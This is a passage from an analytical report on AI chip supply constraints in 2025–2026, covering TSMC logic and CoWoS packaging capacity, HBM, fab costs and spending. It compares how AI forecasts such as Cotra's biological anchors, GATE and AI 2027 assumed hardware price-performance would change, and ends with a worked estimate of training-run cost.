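The top figure comes from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the packaging figure from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), and the last figure from Epoch AI.

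In the meantime, TSMC can get more wafers out of its existing machines and convert lines from one process to another. For example, it is converting some 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, which helps customers who want 3 nm chips but reduces 5 nm capacity.

### From two dozen manufacturers to three

In the early 2000s, about two dozen companies made chips on the most advanced process of the day. Now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do so in volume. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018.

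The main reason is scale. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month at N2 costs $28–30 billion. At 90 percent utilisation and $30,000 a wafer, such a fab has to sell $16 billion worth of wafers a year, more than Samsung's entire foundry business sells. Dong's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* ("Following Samsung, will TSMC raise prices 10–15% on every process?") gives Counterpoint's market shares for early 2026 as 73 percent for TSMC and 7 percent for Samsung. TSMC's revenue that quarter was $35.9 billion, which implies about $3.4 billion for Samsung, or $14 billion a year.

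Research costs work the same way. TSMC spent $30 billion on research and development over five years, an average of $6 billion a year. That is 5 percent of its 2025 revenue, but it would be more than 40 percent of Samsung's foundry revenue. A company that falls behind has to spread the cost of catching up over fewer wafers.

Customers can't switch foundries quickly either. Wei says a chip designer needs two or three years to learn to make full use of a new process, and another one or two to bring the product to volume production. So when TSMC runs short, Samsung and Intel can relieve little of the shortage within a year.

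### What limited AI chips in 2025

An AI processor needs logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and a shortage of any one of them limits how many processors can be made. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the logic wafers made on 3 to 5 nm processes.

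To get these shares, Epoch AI first estimated how many chips each company sold, mostly by dividing revenue by price, and added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It then moved the demand back in time, because a die leaves the fab weeks before the finished chip ships. Die sizes, yields and memory per chip gave the amount of each input that the chips had used up. Finally, it divided by the total supply:

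- For logic, TSMC's revenue from each process divided by the estimated wafer price, scaled up for other manufacturers: 3.2–3.5 million wafers.
- For packaging, reported monthly capacity at the end of each year, with a straight line drawn between the years: 580,000–625,000 wafers.
- For memory, Micron's estimates of the size of the HBM market: about $31.6 billion.

Epoch AI ran the calculation as a Monte Carlo simulation, as it did for the cost of the B200, and reported the median.

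Epoch AI concludes that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were the main bottlenecks in 2025. The evidence is better for packaging than for memory. AI chips' share of packaging is measured against capacity, so a share above 90 percent means that the lines were nearly full. Their share of HBM is measured against what suppliers sold. Almost no other products use HBM, so that share would be high even if half the HBM lines were idle. The evidence for a memory bottleneck is the shortage and the price increases that followed.

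The shares also show how far AI could grow at the expense of other products. With total supply fixed, the four designers could have increased their use of packaging by at most about 11 percent (1 ÷ 0.9), because they already used about 90 percent of it. But they could have doubled their logic wafers by taking only 14 percent of those that went into phones, computers and everything else (12 ÷ 88).

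This reserve runs out quickly, though. Three doublings take 12 percent to 96.

### Packaging catches up

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures come from analysts and the trade press. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI's sources gave 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. Later estimates are higher. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000, and TechNews reports that the bank Mizuho raised its estimate from 120,000 to 140,000 in July. The best guess seems to be about 130,000 wafers a month.

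| Date | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–140,000 |
| 2027 (market rumour) | at least 200,000 |
| 2028 (reported plan) | 260,000 |

Packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years. No leading-edge fab could have expanded that fast, but packaging machines arrive within months and packaging costs far less than fabrication. TSMC spends 10 to 20 percent of its capital budget on packaging, testing, mask-making and other items combined.

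Packaging was still short in 2026 because demand grew along with supply. Wei said in July that packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed Intel's rival technology because it would help him sell more wafers. By November, TSMC was giving AI processors priority, and makers of server CPUs were taking their packaging orders to companies such as ASE and Amkor, as DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS* (2026) ("Server CPUs turn to CoWoS-like packaging") reports. AI chips were therefore displacing other chips in packaging, which had seemed impossible, but this frees only the small share of capacity that AI was not already using.

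The number of chips also grows more slowly than the number of wafers, because packages are getting bigger. According to Zhang, TSMC now mass-produces packages with five times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and is developing ones with 9 and 14 times that area. A wafer holds fewer of these larger packages, though each does more computing.

### Logic becomes a limit in 2026

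By 2026, leading-edge logic chips were also in short supply. Wei said in January that TSMC's wafer supply was the bottleneck, and in June that demand "has outstripped what we can supply", according to *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026). In the third quarter, 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were scarce, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

As a seller, TSMC has reasons to talk up demand, but it has also spent money to meet it. TSMC used to stop adding capacity for a process once that capacity reached a target. In April it dropped this practice for 3 nm and announced three new fabs, and in October it announced a fourth. It expects production to start in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, at a second Tainan fab in the first half of 2028, and in Japan in 2028.

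Epoch AI's 12 percent figure for logic is an average over two groups of processes, which partly explains how a shortage developed so quickly. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use the 5 nm family, but newer AI chips such as Google's TPU v7 use 3 nm, where they compete with the best phone processors for capacity. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates put world output of 3 nm wafers in 2025 at about 1.4 million, compared with 2.4 million for the 5 nm family.

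DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導* (2026) ("TSMC to dominate packaging of high-end computing chips in 2027") forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end AI accelerators in 2027. At the 60 percent die yield assumed earlier, a wafer provides about 19 chips with two large dies each. If all 26 million accelerators were like this, they would need 1.35 million wafers, which is 35 percent of 2025 output on 3 to 5 nm, or 95 percent of output on 3 nm alone. The real number will be lower because some accelerators are smaller or use older processes, but there is no longer a large reserve of leading-edge logic capacity for AI chips to draw on.

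The forecast of 26 million chips is at least consistent with the packaging figures. In the forecast, TSMC packages 85.8 percent of the chips, or 22.3 million. If CoWoS capacity rises from 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000 during 2027, TSMC can process about 2 million wafers that year, so each wafer would have to hold 11 packages. A wafer has room for about 14 packages the size of a B200's.

So far, AI chips have mostly used the growth in TSMC's output rather than wafers that had been going to phones. TSMC's revenue averaged $30.5 billion a quarter in 2025 and reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, accounted for $14 billion of the increase. Revenue from phone chips rose by about $1 billion, roughly in line with TSMC's price increases, so the number of phone wafers may hardly have changed.

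### What chip makers are spending

TSMC spent $29.8 billion on new capacity and other capital projects in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it budgeted $52–56 billion for the year. It raised this to $60–64 billion in July and left it unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC has not given a figure for 2027. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect $75 billion on average, while CLSA expects $80 billion, Goldman Sachs $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

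The amount of capacity this buys has grown much more slowly than the spending, and this is where Rock's law does most of its damage. TSMC's figures for the last three and the last five years imply that it spent $66 billion in 2021 and 2022 together, or $33 billion a year. Bajarin puts the cost of capacity for 50,000 wafers a month at $16 billion for N5 and about $29 billion for N2. If the whole budget went on one process:

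2021–22: $33 billion ÷ $16 billion × 50,000 ≈ 103,000 wafers a month

2026: $62 billion ÷ $29 billion × 50,000 ≈ 107,000 wafers a month

TSMC's capital budget has nearly doubled but pays for about the same amount of new wafer capacity. This comparison is oversimplified, because TSMC was already buying 3 nm equipment in 2022 and spends part of every budget on other things. TSMC has confirmed that capacity is getting more expensive, but not by how much. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in January that N2 capacity costs "substantially" more than the same amount of N3 capacity, and that the next process, A14, will cost more again. A forecaster who assumes that chip supply grows as fast as capital spending will therefore overestimate supply.

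Announced investments are an even worse guide. In July, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $165 billion to $265 billion, but Wei declined to give a schedule and said the timing would depend on the market.

TSMC expects annual capacity for its N2 family to more than double in 2027, and it is building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, with five or six more planned abroad. It still expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to Park (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* ("TSMC: 'No sign at all of slowing chip demand'"). Park also reports that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year.

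A shortage of lithography machines could hold back the expansion. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and won't be able to meet demand through 2028, according to a TechSpot headline. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced plans to expand its EUV capacity for 2028. TSMC told investors that day that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, but by October Huang was calling equipment supply tight.

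Memory makers face similar delays. In late 2025, Micron planned to produce the first wafers at its new Idaho fab in mid-2027, and Samsung planned to open a fifth production line at Pyeongtaek in 2028. These dates fit IDC's view that the memory shortage will not ease until the second half of 2028.

### How many AI chips $10 billion buys

Suppose that TSMC spends $10 billion on N2 capacity and uses all of it for AI chips with two 800 mm² dies each, like the B200. With the assumptions used earlier for cost, utilisation and yield:

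$10 billion ÷ $29 billion × 50,000 ≈ 17,200 wafers a month

17,200 × 12 × 0.9 ≈ 186,000 wafers a year

186,000 × 64 dies × 0.6 ÷ 2 ≈ 3.6 million chips a year

Some chips fail in packaging. The 79 percent packaging yield implied by Epoch AI's B200 estimate would leave 2.8 million chips a year, and the 98 percent yield that Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* would leave 3.5 million. About 3 million a year is a reasonable round figure. Each chip would have more transistors than a B200 because N2 is denser.

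If TSMC commits the money for a new fab at the start of 2027, the fab will be ready between early 2029 and early 2030 and will reach full output between 2030 and 2032. The investment therefore can't affect the price of a training run in 2028.

The logic fab's chips also need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Packaging 3.6 million chips a year takes about 21,000 CoWoS wafers a month, or 30 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025. If each chip carries 288 GB of HBM, as the B300 does, the chips need about a billion gigabytes a year. The whole HBM market of 2025 was equivalent to about 2.3 billion gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte.

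The price of a fab has little effect on the cost of each chip. Writing off $10 billion over five years costs $2 billion a year, or about $670 per chip, which is 2 percent of a $35,000 selling price. If fabs doubled in price, chip prices would have to rise by only about 2 percent to cover the increase, but $10 billion would then build the capacity for half as many chips.

### Why manufacturers hold back

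The 3 million chips would sell for about $105 billion a year. TSMC would receive $5.6 billion of that for 186,000 wafers at $30,000 each, plus a payment for packaging. A chip designer would therefore much rather have one fab too many than one too few, but TSMC has to be more careful because it owns the fabs and would pay for an empty one.

TSMC also can't take its customers' forecasts at face value. Wei believes each customer is honest, but "all the truth together is not a truth." If three AI companies each expect to win half the market and order accordingly, their orders add up to 150 percent of the market. TSMC now sends teams to check on the construction of data centres in the United States, to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

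Past gluts are another reason for caution. SK hynix lost money in 2023, when memory was oversupplied, and three years later it had an operating margin of 80 percent. Samsung's foundry business lost money for four years. A fab approved at the top of such a cycle may open at the bottom, and a $29 billion fab costs $5.8 billion a year in depreciation even if it makes nothing.

TSMC also depends increasingly on a few buyers. An analyst on the July call thought the top five customers accounted for a larger share of its business than ever before. Wei answered that this was not a concern, because new companies keep entering the AI industry. But most of these companies depend on the same AI boom, so having more of them would do little to protect TSMC if the boom ended.

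Investors have become less sure that the boom will last. On the day of TSMC's October results, Samsung, SK hynix and other Asian technology shares fell sharply, amid doubts about whether AI companies could keep financing their data centres. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. TSMC replied that it saw no sign of weaker demand and estimated that demand still exceeded supply, even after allowing for customers' finances and access to power.

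TSMC does not need investors' money. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, and its operations brought in twice as much that quarter as it spent on new capacity. Falling share prices could still hurt it, because some of its customers have to borrow or issue shares to pay for their chips.

TSMC also faces pressure to expand, because customers will help its rivals grow if it builds too little. Wei said in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. He also said it was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, the chip complex Elon Musk plans to build, provided TSMC runs the plant.

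Prepayment can narrow the gap between what buyers want and what manufacturers are willing to build. TSMC reportedly demands cash for orders above a customer's credit limit, which protects it from customers that take wafers and can't pay, but not from an empty fab in 2030. Protecting it from that would require customers to put down a deposit before construction starts and lose it if they don't order. A deposit of $11.6 billion, for example, would cover two years of write-offs on a $29 billion fab. The risk would then lie with the companies that expect to profit most from the extra chips, though only the richest could afford it.

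### When electricity or data centres are the limit

More chips increase the supply of computing only if there are buildings and power for them. In January, Wei said the bottleneck was wafers, "not the power consumption", and that cloud companies had told him they began planning their power supply five or six years earlier. But those companies were competing for TSMC's wafers, so they had a strong incentive to say they were ready.

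Power could soon become a tighter limit than chip fabrication. If the 26 million accelerators forecast for 2027 used 2.1 kilowatts each, as SemiAnalysis's figures for the GB300 imply, they would need about 55 gigawatts, the output of 55 large nuclear reactors. Demand will rise by less than that, because many will use less power and some will replace older chips. But if data centre construction falls behind chip production, extra fab capacity will only add to the stock of uninstalled chips.

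## How AI forecasts have used hardware price trends

Many forecasts of AI progress begin with how much computation a developer will be able to afford. For a single training run:

training compute (FLOP) = spending on the run ($) × computation per dollar (FLOP per $)

Assumptions about hardware prices enter through the last term. In several well-known forecasts, the assumed gain is 32 to 38 percent a year, though their conclusions are decades apart. Very little of this comes from the cost of making a chip.

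### Assumptions based on past prices

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. Her report is known as "biological anchors" because she estimated the computation required from biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, which means 32 percent more computation per dollar each year. A dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and that amount would level off at 10²⁴ FLOP by 2100.

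Lennart Heim's essay *Transformative AI and Compute* lists where Cotra thought the next twenty years of gains could come from. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of 3 and chip designs for AI a factor of 6. Three further factors of 2 would come from chip makers spreading research costs over more years, from lower sale prices as designs change less often, and from economies of scale and specialisation:

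3 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144

That is one doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the rate she used. The forecast is therefore based on observed price-performance and a judgement about what could sustain it. Fabrication cost matters only for some of the factors. A combined factor of 8 depends on chips getting cheaper as the industry matures, but so far the margins of TSMC, SK hynix and Nvidia have risen or stayed very high.

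The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations per dollar is harder to defend than the trend. At one-third of peak speed, the utilisation Cotra assumed, a B300 drawing 2.1 kilowatts performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations per dollar of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the chip were free, reaching the ceiling would require operations to use about 70,000 times less energy, or electricity to become much cheaper. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers has improved 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, a 70,000-fold improvement would take another 38 years.

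Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, used a price trend for a different purpose. They wanted to know how much of a cluster's purchase price to charge to one training run, since the owner still has the chips afterwards. They assumed that hardware loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), because that was how fast new chips improved in 32-bit price-performance. Performance per dollar then rises 38 percent a year, and a chip keeps 72 percent of its value from one year to the next. The charge for each hour of training is:

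cost per chip-hour ≈ value at the start of training × 0.14 × ln 10 ÷ 8,760 hours

If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, an hour of use costs $1.47 when the hardware is new and $1.07 a year later. Faster progress in hardware raises the initial hourly cost because a new chip loses its value sooner.

The study's main result, that the cost of leading training runs grew 2.4 times a year, depends very little on the depreciation rate of 0.14. Cottier and colleagues varied this rate within reasonable limits and got similar growth. They also priced the same kind of runs at cloud rental rates and found growth of 2.5 times a year, although the costs were about twice as high. The main figures cover only hardware and energy for the final run, not staff. Including experiments and failed attempts would multiply the computation by 1.2 to 4.

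*GATE* (2025), an economic model by Epoch AI, calculates the rate of hardware progress from investment in research. In the model, companies and governments fund hardware research, which raises the computation each dollar buys. AI then automates work and increases the money available to invest. Computation per dollar of hardware starts at 10¹⁸ FLOP per year and has a ceiling of 10²³. The starting value is about right for an H100, which at peak speed performs 3.1 × 10²² 16-bit operations a year and cost $30,000 in 2023.

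*GATE*'s units differ from Cotra's, but if a chip lasts five years and runs at a third of its peak speed, *GATE*'s ceiling converts to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP per dollar over the chip's life, about a sixth of hers. Users can change the limit, which is sensible because nobody knows it to within a factor of ten. The model includes the cost of expanding capacity quickly, but it assumes a single benevolent planner instead of competing companies, so it leaves out Nvidia's margin and the price of chips in a shortage.

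### Forecasts that start from silicon

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, come closest to using the historical record of chip fabrication. They cite the fact that transistor costs have stopped falling since the 28 nm node, and argue that semiconductor physics is beginning to limit energy efficiency. They estimate that 2023 hardware was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a human brain, and expect it to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in 15 years, mostly through chip design.

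The sceptics' upper limit, a factor of 100 in 15 years, is 36 percent a year. That is slightly faster than Cotra's central assumption, which gives a factor of 64 over the same period. The sceptics are pessimistic instead because they require AI to do most human work for less than $25 an hour, give hardware and software together a 16 percent chance of meeting that price, and multiply that chance by nine other probabilities.

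Their argument also depends on how many wafers the AI systems would need. They write that 100,000 wafers would be easy to produce, but a billion would be nearly impossible. Bajarin puts the cost of a fab that makes 50,000 N2 wafers a month at about $29 billion. Making a billion wafers in ten years would take about 167 such fabs running at full capacity, which would cost $4.8 trillion. Fab costs are more useful for judging whether that many wafers could be made than for predicting the price of a chip.

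AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025 alongside a scenario of very rapid AI progress, also counts silicon. Its unit is the H100 equivalent, the computing power of one H100. It projects that the world's stock will grow from 10 million of these in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or 2.25 times a year:

1.35 (chip efficiency) × 1.65 (chip production) ≈ 2.2

The efficiency term measures performance for a given amount of silicon, so chips could improve as forecast and still become more expensive. The calculation leaves out wafer prices and Nvidia's margin. This is reasonable for a forecast of quantity over less than three years, because production takes years to expand whatever the price.

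| Forecast | Assumed yearly gain | Main basis | Important omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 32% per dollar | Past price-performance and judgement | Shortages and rising margins |
| Cottier and colleagues | 38% per dollar | Observed 32-bit price-performance | Gains from shorter number formats |
| GATE | Depends on research spending | Starting efficiency, returns to research and a ceiling | Market power |
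| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | At most 36% | Transistor costs, chip design and energy limits | Changes in sellers' margins |
| AI 2027 | 35% for a given amount of silicon | Chip performance and production | Price |

### Purchase prices since the forecasts

Purchase price-performance grew 40 to 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, faster than the 32 percent that Cotra assumed and the 36 percent that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated as a limit. That growth reflects only one change of chip generation, which is not enough to refute a 15-year forecast.

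Cotra also predicted the level of computation per dollar, which is a stricter test. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million to train, in 2023 dollars. That is 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, nearly three times what she had expected for 2025 once both figures are in 2020 dollars. The estimate spreads the cost of the hardware over its life, so it also depends on an assumption about depreciation. Computation per dollar rose by about 32 percent a year between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Grok 4. That is very close to the rate she predicted, though two training runs are too few to establish a trend.

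Her guess about spending was also good. According to Heim, the most expensive training run in a published paper had cost roughly $1 million when she wrote, and she expected spending on a single run to reach $1 billion by 2025. Training Grok 4 cost a little under half of her $1 billion forecast, in 2020 dollars. A version of her model with inputs from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, assumed $35 million.

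The forecast underestimated progress in algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's data with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who extended her model. Both forecasters were close on spending and on computation per dollar, but they expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

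Raising hardware progress from 32 to 49 percent a year multiplies the total gain over five years by 1.8, while raising algorithmic progress from 30 to 200 percent multiplies it by 65, so the hardware assumption looks unimportant by comparison. The price forecast turned out to be one of the better parts of Cotra's model, although she had thought it was probably the least informed, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*.

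### Rental prices since the forecasts

The result is different for developers who rent hardware. The table below applies Cotra's one-third utilisation to 16-bit speeds and corrects for inflation of roughly 25 percent since 2020. She assumed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2025 and 5.3 × 10¹⁷ for 2026.

| How the developer gets the chip | Cost per hour | FLOP per 2020 dollar | Multiple of Cotra's assumption |
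|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | 8.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 |
| B300, owner's cost in the earlier example, 2026 | $3.73 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 |
| H100, rented in late November 2026 | $2.95 | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 0.95 |
| B300, rented in late November 2026 | $10.87 | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.65 |

In 2025 a renter got about twice the computation Cotra had expected. After the rent rises of 2026, a renter with an H100 got about what she expected and one with a B300 got a third less. An owner of the same B300 was still well ahead of her forecast. So whether her price assumption was too pessimistic or too optimistic in late 2026 depends on who was buying. (Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double all four amounts.)

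The depreciation rate in the training-cost study was a less accurate guide to rental prices. If the one-year rental price of an H100 had fallen at that rate, it would have gone from $3.05 in the first half of 2023 to about $1.16 three years later. It was $2.40 in April 2026, and even at its low point in October 2025 it was above the level the rate implied.

This makes the method hard to apply to a training run in 2026. If the owner's chips held their value, the amortised cost of the run is close to zero apart from power and upkeep, even though the owner gave up record rents by using them. Cottier and colleagues could use cloud prices as a check on growth because estimates from cloud prices and from amortised costs moved together until 2023. In late 2026 the market rent of a B300 was nearly three times the owner's cost, compared with an average ratio of about two in their data, so a trend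 that mixes the two methods would not reliably measure growth.

The quantity forecast in AI 2027 can't be tested against prices, but its growth rate looks reasonable so far. Epoch AI finds that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, though in November it put growth over the most recent year at 2.6 times. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on the AI 2027 forecast, puts current growth at around 2.2 times a year and expects it to slow to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines. Chip production may already be growing a little more slowly than the assumed 1.65 times a year. TSMC's packaging capacity will grow 1.54 times during 2027 if it rises from about 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month.

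### Budgets have mattered more than prices

Training compute has grown mainly because companies spend more. To divide the growth between the two causes, one can use logarithms, because the factors multiply:

share due to budgets = log(yearly growth in spending) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute)

Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to those that were among the ten fastest when they came into operation between 2019 and 2025. Each year, performance grew by a factor of 2.5 and hardware cost by a factor of 1.9, so performance per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.3 (2.5 ÷ 1.9). Larger budgets account for 70 percent of the growth in performance.

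Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the compute used in training runs grows by a factor of 5 a year and their cost by a factor of 3.5. Compute per dollar therefore grows by a factor of 1.43 a year, close to the 1.49 that Epoch AI measured for chip purchases.

| Data | Growth in compute | Growth in spending | Compute per dollar | Share due to budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
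| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 1.9× | 1.3× | 70% |
| Training runs, older estimates | 4.1× | 2.4× | 1.7× | 62% |
| Training runs, November 2026 | 5× | 3.5× | 1.4× | 78% |

At the latest rates, training compute grows by a factor of 3,125 over five years. Higher spending accounts for a factor of 525 and cheaper computation for a factor of 6. Falling prices account for more of the growth in the older estimates, partly because developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic in those years and got a large one-time gain.

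Epoch AI's figures for spending growth differ. Its model-by-model series still shows costs growing 2.4 times a year since 2016. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, however, the cost of the most expensive known run rose from $40 million to $500 million in 28 months, or about 3 times a year. The older trend would have put Grok 4 at about $305 million. The forecast by Cottier and colleagues of a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027 therefore looks likely to be met, perhaps early, but public data can't confirm it. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run more than a year after its release, and the latest growth rates rest on very little public evidence from 2026.

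The cost of leading supercomputers has also moved ahead of its trend. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and cost about $7 billion. If that cost grew 1.9 times a year, the leading system of November 2026 would cost about $20 billion. The largest known site is now Colossus 2, which Epoch AI estimates has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If it consisted entirely of B300s bought at the median advertised server price, it would have 600,000 chips and cost about $41 billion, which implies growth of 2.9 times a year. One site is a noisy measure and large buyers pay less than advertised prices, but even at half the price the system would be on the old trend.

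Cotra and Davidson did not account for longer training runs. Companies spend some of the extra money on training for longer, which raises the cost of a run without requiring a larger cluster.

### How long budgets can keep growing

A company's spending can grow much faster than the economy only while that spending is small. Cotra capped the cost of a training run at 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy, based on a comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each cost around half a percent. For the United States today, 1 percent is roughly $300 billion, or 600 times the cost of Grok 4. Spending would reach that cap about five years after mid-2025 if it grew 3.5 times a year, or seven years after if it grew 2.4 times a year. Cotra's own model assumes that spending doubles only every two years after 2025, so it reaches the cap in about 2042.

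Once spending can grow no faster than GDP, cheaper computation has to supply nearly all further growth. Suppose that budgets grow 600-fold in five years and then by 3 percent a year:

| Source of growth in training compute | After 5 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budgets | 600× | 1,250× |
| Cheaper computation, at 32% a year | 4× | 4,100× |
| Cheaper computation, at 10% a year | 1.6× | 17× |

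Choosing an annual rate of 32 percent rather than 10 percent changes the five-year forecast by a factor of 2.5 and the thirty-year forecast by a factor of about 240. A forecast of training compute for 2030 can therefore be roughly right even if the hardware trend behind it is badly wrong, but a forecast for 2055 can't. This is why the blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten replies that human-level AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the later decades of her price curve don't matter, but this reply works only if one accepts the short timeline.

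Some past warnings that budgets would soon hit a limit were premature. In 2018 Ryan Carey noted that the computation used in leading AI projects was doubling every 3.5 months, while computation per dollar grew 4 to 12 times more slowly. The essay *On AI and Compute* concluded that even companies the size of Google could not keep up the pace for more than about two and a half years. Growth slowed from more than tenfold a year to about fivefold, but spending kept rising for eight years. Carey estimated that a government-scale project could keep up the pace for 3.5 to 10 years from 2018, and the upper end of that range has not quite passed.

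The limits are closer now. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and that spending is quadrupling every year. At that rate, its total computing bill would pass 1 percent of US GDP in about 18 months, though a single training run would account for only part of it. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) still concluded in August, before AI shares fell in the autumn, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

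Leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can also grow faster than the industry by renting or buying a larger share of AI computing power, most of which still belongs to other users, according to Epoch AI. They can't do this for many years either. Once they have most of the computing power, their growth will depend on total production, and the world already spends almost $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

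Treating budgets and prices as independent may also be wrong. Growing sales pay for the research that makes the next chip better, so *GATE* models hardware progress as dependent on investment. If spending levels off, price-performance may improve more slowly just when forecasters need it most. Cotra expected some effect in the opposite direction, because designs that change less often give manufacturers time to recover their costs and cut prices. AI spending has grown throughout the period these forecasts cover, so their track record offers almost no evidence on which effect would be stronger.

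## A worked forecast of training cost under different assumptions

Take a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. With the size fixed, only the price of computing can change the cost. (The leading runs of 2030 could be hundreds of times larger if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, so the figures below do not predict what AI companies will spend.) The calculation has two steps:

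chip-hours = FLOP needed ÷ (chip speed in FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The result covers the computing for the final run and leaves out staff, experiments and failed attempts.

### The 2026 base case

Nvidia rates the B200 in its standard eight-chip server at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, without skipping zeros. Utilisation is the share of that peak speed that a run sustains. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model, which it trained in 16-bit arithmetic on up to 16,000 H100s, so 40 percent is a reasonable assumption for a large, well-run cluster:

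10²⁷ ÷ (2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 309 million chip-hours

The price of those hours depends on how the developer gets its chips:

| How the developer gets B200s | Price per hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Owns them | $3.14 | $0.97 billion |
| Rents under contract | about $5 | $1.54 billion |
| Rents at the short-term price of early December | $8.92 | $2.75 billion |

The owner's price uses the same formula and running costs as the earlier B300 example, with $35,000 for the chip and $17,500 for the rest of the server. The run costs about $0.80 billion by the method of Cottier and colleagues, which adds 23 percent for networking. This estimate is lower partly because the method leaves out interest and idle time.

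Two pieces of evidence support a contract price of around $5. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026) reports that cloud providers told Baseten, a company that runs AI models for others, that its B200 rate would rise from $2.63 to $5.10 an hour at its October contract renewal. Cape Fear Advisors calculates from SpaceX's filings that SpaceX's contract with Anthropic works out at about $5.27 per chip-hour and its contract with Google at about $11.46. Both contracts have a 90-day exit, so commitment length can't explain why the Google price is more than twice the Anthropic price.

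The $5 price also assumes the developer has other work for the chips. A company that rented them for five years and used them for only 100 days would pay for 18 times as many hours as it needed.

Martin Casado of the venture capital firm a16z has put the cost of training a frontier model at $3–5 billion, according to Dong's *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”* ("Top venture firm a16z: leading talent pours into AI infrastructure"). At $5 an hour, that would pay for 1.9 to 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or less if his figure includes experiments. The base case is therefore at least the right order of magnitude.

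### Four projections to 2030

Three of the cases start from the contract price and differ only in how fast the amount of computing a dollar buys grows. In the fourth, a developer has to pay the short-term price during a long shortage. All amounts are in billions of 2026 dollars.

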